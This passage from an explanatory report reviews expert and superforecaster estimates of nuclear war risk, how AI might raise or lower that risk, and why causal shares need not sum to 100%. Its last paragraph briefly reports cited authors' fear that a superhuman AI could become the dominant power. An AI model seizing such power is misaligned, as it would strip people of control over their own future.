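| 2022, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | End of 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2022, nuclear experts | Same | End of 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
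| 2022, superforecasters | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | End of 2100 | 0.074% | 0.001% |
| 2022, nuclear experts | Same | End of 2100 | 0.55% | 0.007% |
| 2024, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | Before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024, nuclear experts | Same | Before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In 2024, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. If those rates continued for a century, the risk would be about 5% at the low end and 63% at the high end. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study meant to measure disagreement between specialists and skilled forecasters, partly to gauge how uncertain such forecasts are.

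The two groups of superforecasters also contradict each other. Those in 2022 put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1.83%, while those in 2024 put the chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045 at 1%. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so over the same period the first outcome can't be more likely than the second. The 2022 forecast covers five more years, but that explains only part of the gap. The groups also had different members, and the first answered in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. But differences this small between estimates for rare events may mean very little.

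The experts' estimates also differ from the fault tree's. In 2024 the median expert gave a 1.3% chance that a state would detonate a nuclear weapon by 2030 because it wrongly thought it was under attack. That is about 0.23% a year for the whole world, a quarter of Barrett and colleagues' median for the United States and Russia alone. The superforecasters gave a 0.1% chance, which implies a yearly risk about a fiftieth of Barrett and colleagues' median.

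It is unclear how far skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the evidence that some people consistently forecast well comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. A forecast made in 2022 for 2100 covers a period more than 150 times as long as six months. Since nobody could check the answers for decades, the researchers also scored participants on how well they predicted the median expert's forecast. In earlier research, people scored this way made forecasts as accurate as those of people rewarded for being right. But nobody has tested this scoring method on events like nuclear war, and an expert community could share the same mistake.

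Earlier forecasts offer a limited check. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but the forecast itself implied an 80% chance of that. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year at 0.35% and rated an accident or false alarm as the most likely cause of escalation.

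Nothing clearly newer has replaced the 2024 survey. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a talk announcement, gives the same medians of 5% and 1%, but these apparently come from the same survey and so are not independent support.

### One detonation, a large exchange and extinction

"Nuclear war" can mean anything from one strike on a military base to human extinction, and its estimated probability depends on which is meant. Superforecasters in the tournament thought a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 was eight times as likely as nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by then. They also thought nuclear weapons were more than 50 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause human extinction by that date.

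A single nuclear detonation could escalate into a large exchange. In the 2024 survey, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths, at 5% by 2045, but would have quadrupled that to roughly 20% if they learned that a state would deliberately use a nuclear weapon before 2030. The median superforecaster would have gone from 1% to about 7%. Most participants therefore thought that a first use would probably not lead to a catastrophe by 2045, although the survey did not specify how large that first use would be.

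The experts' estimate of the chance that nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was seven times as high. FRI attributes much of this difference to disagreement about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Nobody can test the climate models, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where and in what season.

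Published estimates of the worst outcome vary even more. The figures FRI lists for roughly the next century range from 0.005% (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) to 1.58% (Aird, 2021). A 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom gave 1%, and Ord gave 0.1% in 2020. These figures are not fully comparable, because Ord's is for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Extinction is very unlikely on all of these estimates, which fits RAND's conclusion that some people would probably survive.

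The risks of a single detonation and of a large nuclear exchange can also move in opposite directions. Deterrence works partly because leaders fear that any nuclear use might escalate without limit. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* raises this as a problem for efforts to reduce the danger. If AI convinced leaders that they could keep a nuclear exchange small, they might be more willing to start one. The chance of a single detonation would then rise, and the chance of a large exchange could rise or fall, depending on whether the leaders were right.

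### No sound estimate for AI

There appears to be no sound estimate of how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war. In its tournament, FRI listed the effect of AI on nuclear risk among the open questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on whether nuclear deterrence will be undermined within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even a good forecast on that question would not give the chance of war, because deterrence could weaken without anyone attacking.

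The closest estimate comes from the 2024 survey, which asked about a policy on AI. Under the policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, and would suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, while the median superforecaster estimated 7%.

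AI's share of the risk could be larger or smaller than 20%. It could be larger because the policy leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and would do nothing about AI outside nuclear command, such as software that tracks submarines or persuades officials. But an agreement of this kind might also help the five governments avoid misunderstandings unrelated to AI, in which case AI's share could be smaller. The experts answered in the summer of 2024, when the technology was much weaker. About a fifth of them thought the policy would have no effect, and none thought it would make things worse.

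The median survey participant would not have changed their estimate on learning that missile submarines would become easier to detect by 2030. This is surprising, because much of deterrence theory depends on submarines staying hidden. Participants may have doubted that detection would improve enough for a successful first strike, or thought that leaders would hold back anyway.

Adding an amount for AI to one of the forecasts won't supply the missing number, because the forecasts already include some effect of AI and nobody knows how much. People who forecast nuclear risk to 2045 or 2100 presumably thought about new technology, and some of those who gave high figures in 2024 mentioned it.

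### What AI could add or remove

An invented example can at least show which assumptions matter. Suppose that without AI the annual risk of nuclear war would be a constant 0.5%, which is close to the 2022 forecasts for one nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people. The risk over a century would then be 39%. The table shows how different effects of AI would change that figure.

| Effect of AI | Annual rate | Chance over 100 years |
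|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 39% |
| Raises the rate by half for the whole century | 0.75% | 53% |
| Raises it by half for 20 years, then has no effect | 0.75%, then 0.5% | 42% |
| Raises it by half for 20 years, then halves the original rate | 0.75%, then 0.25% | 30% |
| Halves it for the whole century | 0.25% | 22% |
| Raises it tenfold for five years, then has no effect | 5%, then 0.5% | 52% |

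A rise in the rate that lasts 20 years adds only 3 percentage points to the risk over the century, while a permanent rise adds 14. If governments made mistakes with AI at first and then learned from them, the century's risk would depend much less on the early years than on whether they really improved later. In the fourth row, AI raises the rate for two decades but still lowers the risk over the century.

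The last row shows why relying on this pattern can mislead. Five very dangerous years add almost as much risk as a century of moderately higher risk. A sudden breakthrough that made a state fear for its deterrent could produce such a period, and an average over the century would hide it.

The risk AI adds also depends on the baseline. For a war that kills more than 10 million people, the superforecasters' rate was about 0.05% a year, or 5% over a century. Raising that rate by half gives 7% over a century, an increase of about 2 percentage points, compared with 14 in the table for the same proportional increase. Someone who thinks AI makes nuclear war 50% more likely and someone who thinks it adds very little risk may therefore disagree only about the baseline.

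The Federation of American Scientists memo on assessing AI risks lists both stabilising and destabilising effects. The destabilising effects are not necessarily larger, but there is also no good reason to assume that the two cancel out, because they depend on different technologies and could arrive decades apart.

### Why the shares need not add to 100%

The percentages of the risk that come from AI and from people don't have to add up to 100, because a war can have several causes, each of them necessary. If a program reports a false attack during a crisis, and a president believes it and orders a strike, then both the program's error and the president's order were necessary for the war.

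Suppose a large number of simulated centuries produce ten nuclear wars. In six, leaders decide to fight and AI plays no part. In three, AI gives a false warning and a leader acts on it. In one, a delegated launch system fires without a human order. Removing AI would prevent four of the ten wars, so AI is a cause of 40% of them. Removing the leaders' orders would prevent nine, or 90%. These shares add up to 130% because the three wars that began with false warnings count under both causes. The total is arguably 140%, since people built the launch system and switched it on, which would make human decisions a cause of the tenth war too.

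The shares can also add to less than 100%. Suppose a president will launch if either his AI system or his most trusted general recommends it, and both do. Removing only one of them would not prevent the war, so by the same test neither caused it, even though together they did.

The experts' answers in 2024 show a similar overlap. Williams and colleagues asked about six policies, including the one on AI, a crisis communications network and regular safety reviews. The median reductions in risk for the separate policies add up to 94%, but the median expert thought that all six together would only halve the risk. Two policies can each prevent the same war. (The superforecasters' answers show no such overlap: 43% added separately and 42% together.)

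Even within a single model, AI's share of the risk depends on the period. In the invented example, AI raises the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.75%, so it accounts for a third of the annual risk. Over a century, it raises the chance of a nuclear war from 39% to 53%, so it accounts for about a quarter of the total. The share is smaller over a century because in some of the centuries in which AI causes a nuclear war, another would have happened without it.

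A government can compare policies by estimating how far each would reduce the risk on its own. A ban on delegated launch would prevent one of the ten simulated wars, and better checks on false warnings could prevent up to three. Neither would affect the six wars that leaders chose without AI.

### What could change within a century

A forecaster in 1926 estimating the risk of nuclear war by 2026 would not have known what a nuclear weapon was, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. Any estimate for the next hundred years could miss something equally important. Still, several arguments about this century are specific enough to examine.

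One is that people will come to trust machines more. An officer in 2080 may have relied on AI since childhood and may find it odd to question its warnings. More trust would be harmless, or even helpful, if the machines deserved it. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could make nuclear decisions more rational and reduce the misperceptions that start wars. They add that AI tends to improve unevenly, so a system that was excellent at most tasks could still miss something that people grasp intuitively. The risk will rise if people's willingness to act on AI warnings grows faster than the reliability of those warnings. For example, if false alarms became ten times rarer but leaders became twenty times as likely to launch in response to each one, the risk from false alarms would double.

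Promises to keep people in control may also lapse. An American pledge would have to survive 25 presidential terms to last a century, and its wording already changed between 2022 and 2026. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise, especially one that was weak and getting weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to build AGI would make reducing nuclear risk a lower priority and leave less time to negotiate agreements or calm a crisis. However, governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons in war for 81 years without any means of forcing one another to do so, which shows that an unenforceable restraint can last a long time if breaking it is dangerous for everyone.

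More states may acquire nuclear weapons. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected 11 nuclear states by 2050, compared with nine now. That would increase the number of pairs of nuclear states from 36 to 55. The risk would grow more slowly than the number of pairs, because most pairs have no quarrel that could lead to war, but a new nuclear state usually has at least one enemy. In 2024 the median expert thought that a nuclear-armed Iran would raise the risk of catastrophe by about half, and any other new nuclear state by about 30%. The National Academies also expect more unanticipated nuclear events as new nuclear states emerge and existing ones expand their arsenals. New arsenals are likely to be small and vulnerable at first, and automated retaliation looks most attractive to states with such arsenals.

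AI could also change politics so much that today's rates no longer apply. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if developers keep scaling AI up. Much of the century's danger might then fall within a few years, as in the last row of the table. Rendall and colleagues also describe more hopeful possibilities. Rapid growth could remove some of the scarcity that countries fight over. AI could help monitor arms-control agreements, and it might let governments make promises they could not later break.

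Any of these could end the danger of nuclear war for good, and that possibility lowers the total risk over the century even if nobody knows when it would happen. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of nuclear war and a 1% chance that the danger ends permanently. The chance of a nuclear war within the century is then about 26%, compared with 39% if the danger never ends. The reduction is limited because a war may come before the danger ends.

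The danger of nuclear war could end in ways few people would welcome. One state might use advanced AI to dominate all the others, leaving no rival able to fight it. Rendall and colleagues most fear that an AI more intelligent than people would itself become the dominant power. Either outcome would count as a success in a forecast that considered only nuclear wars.
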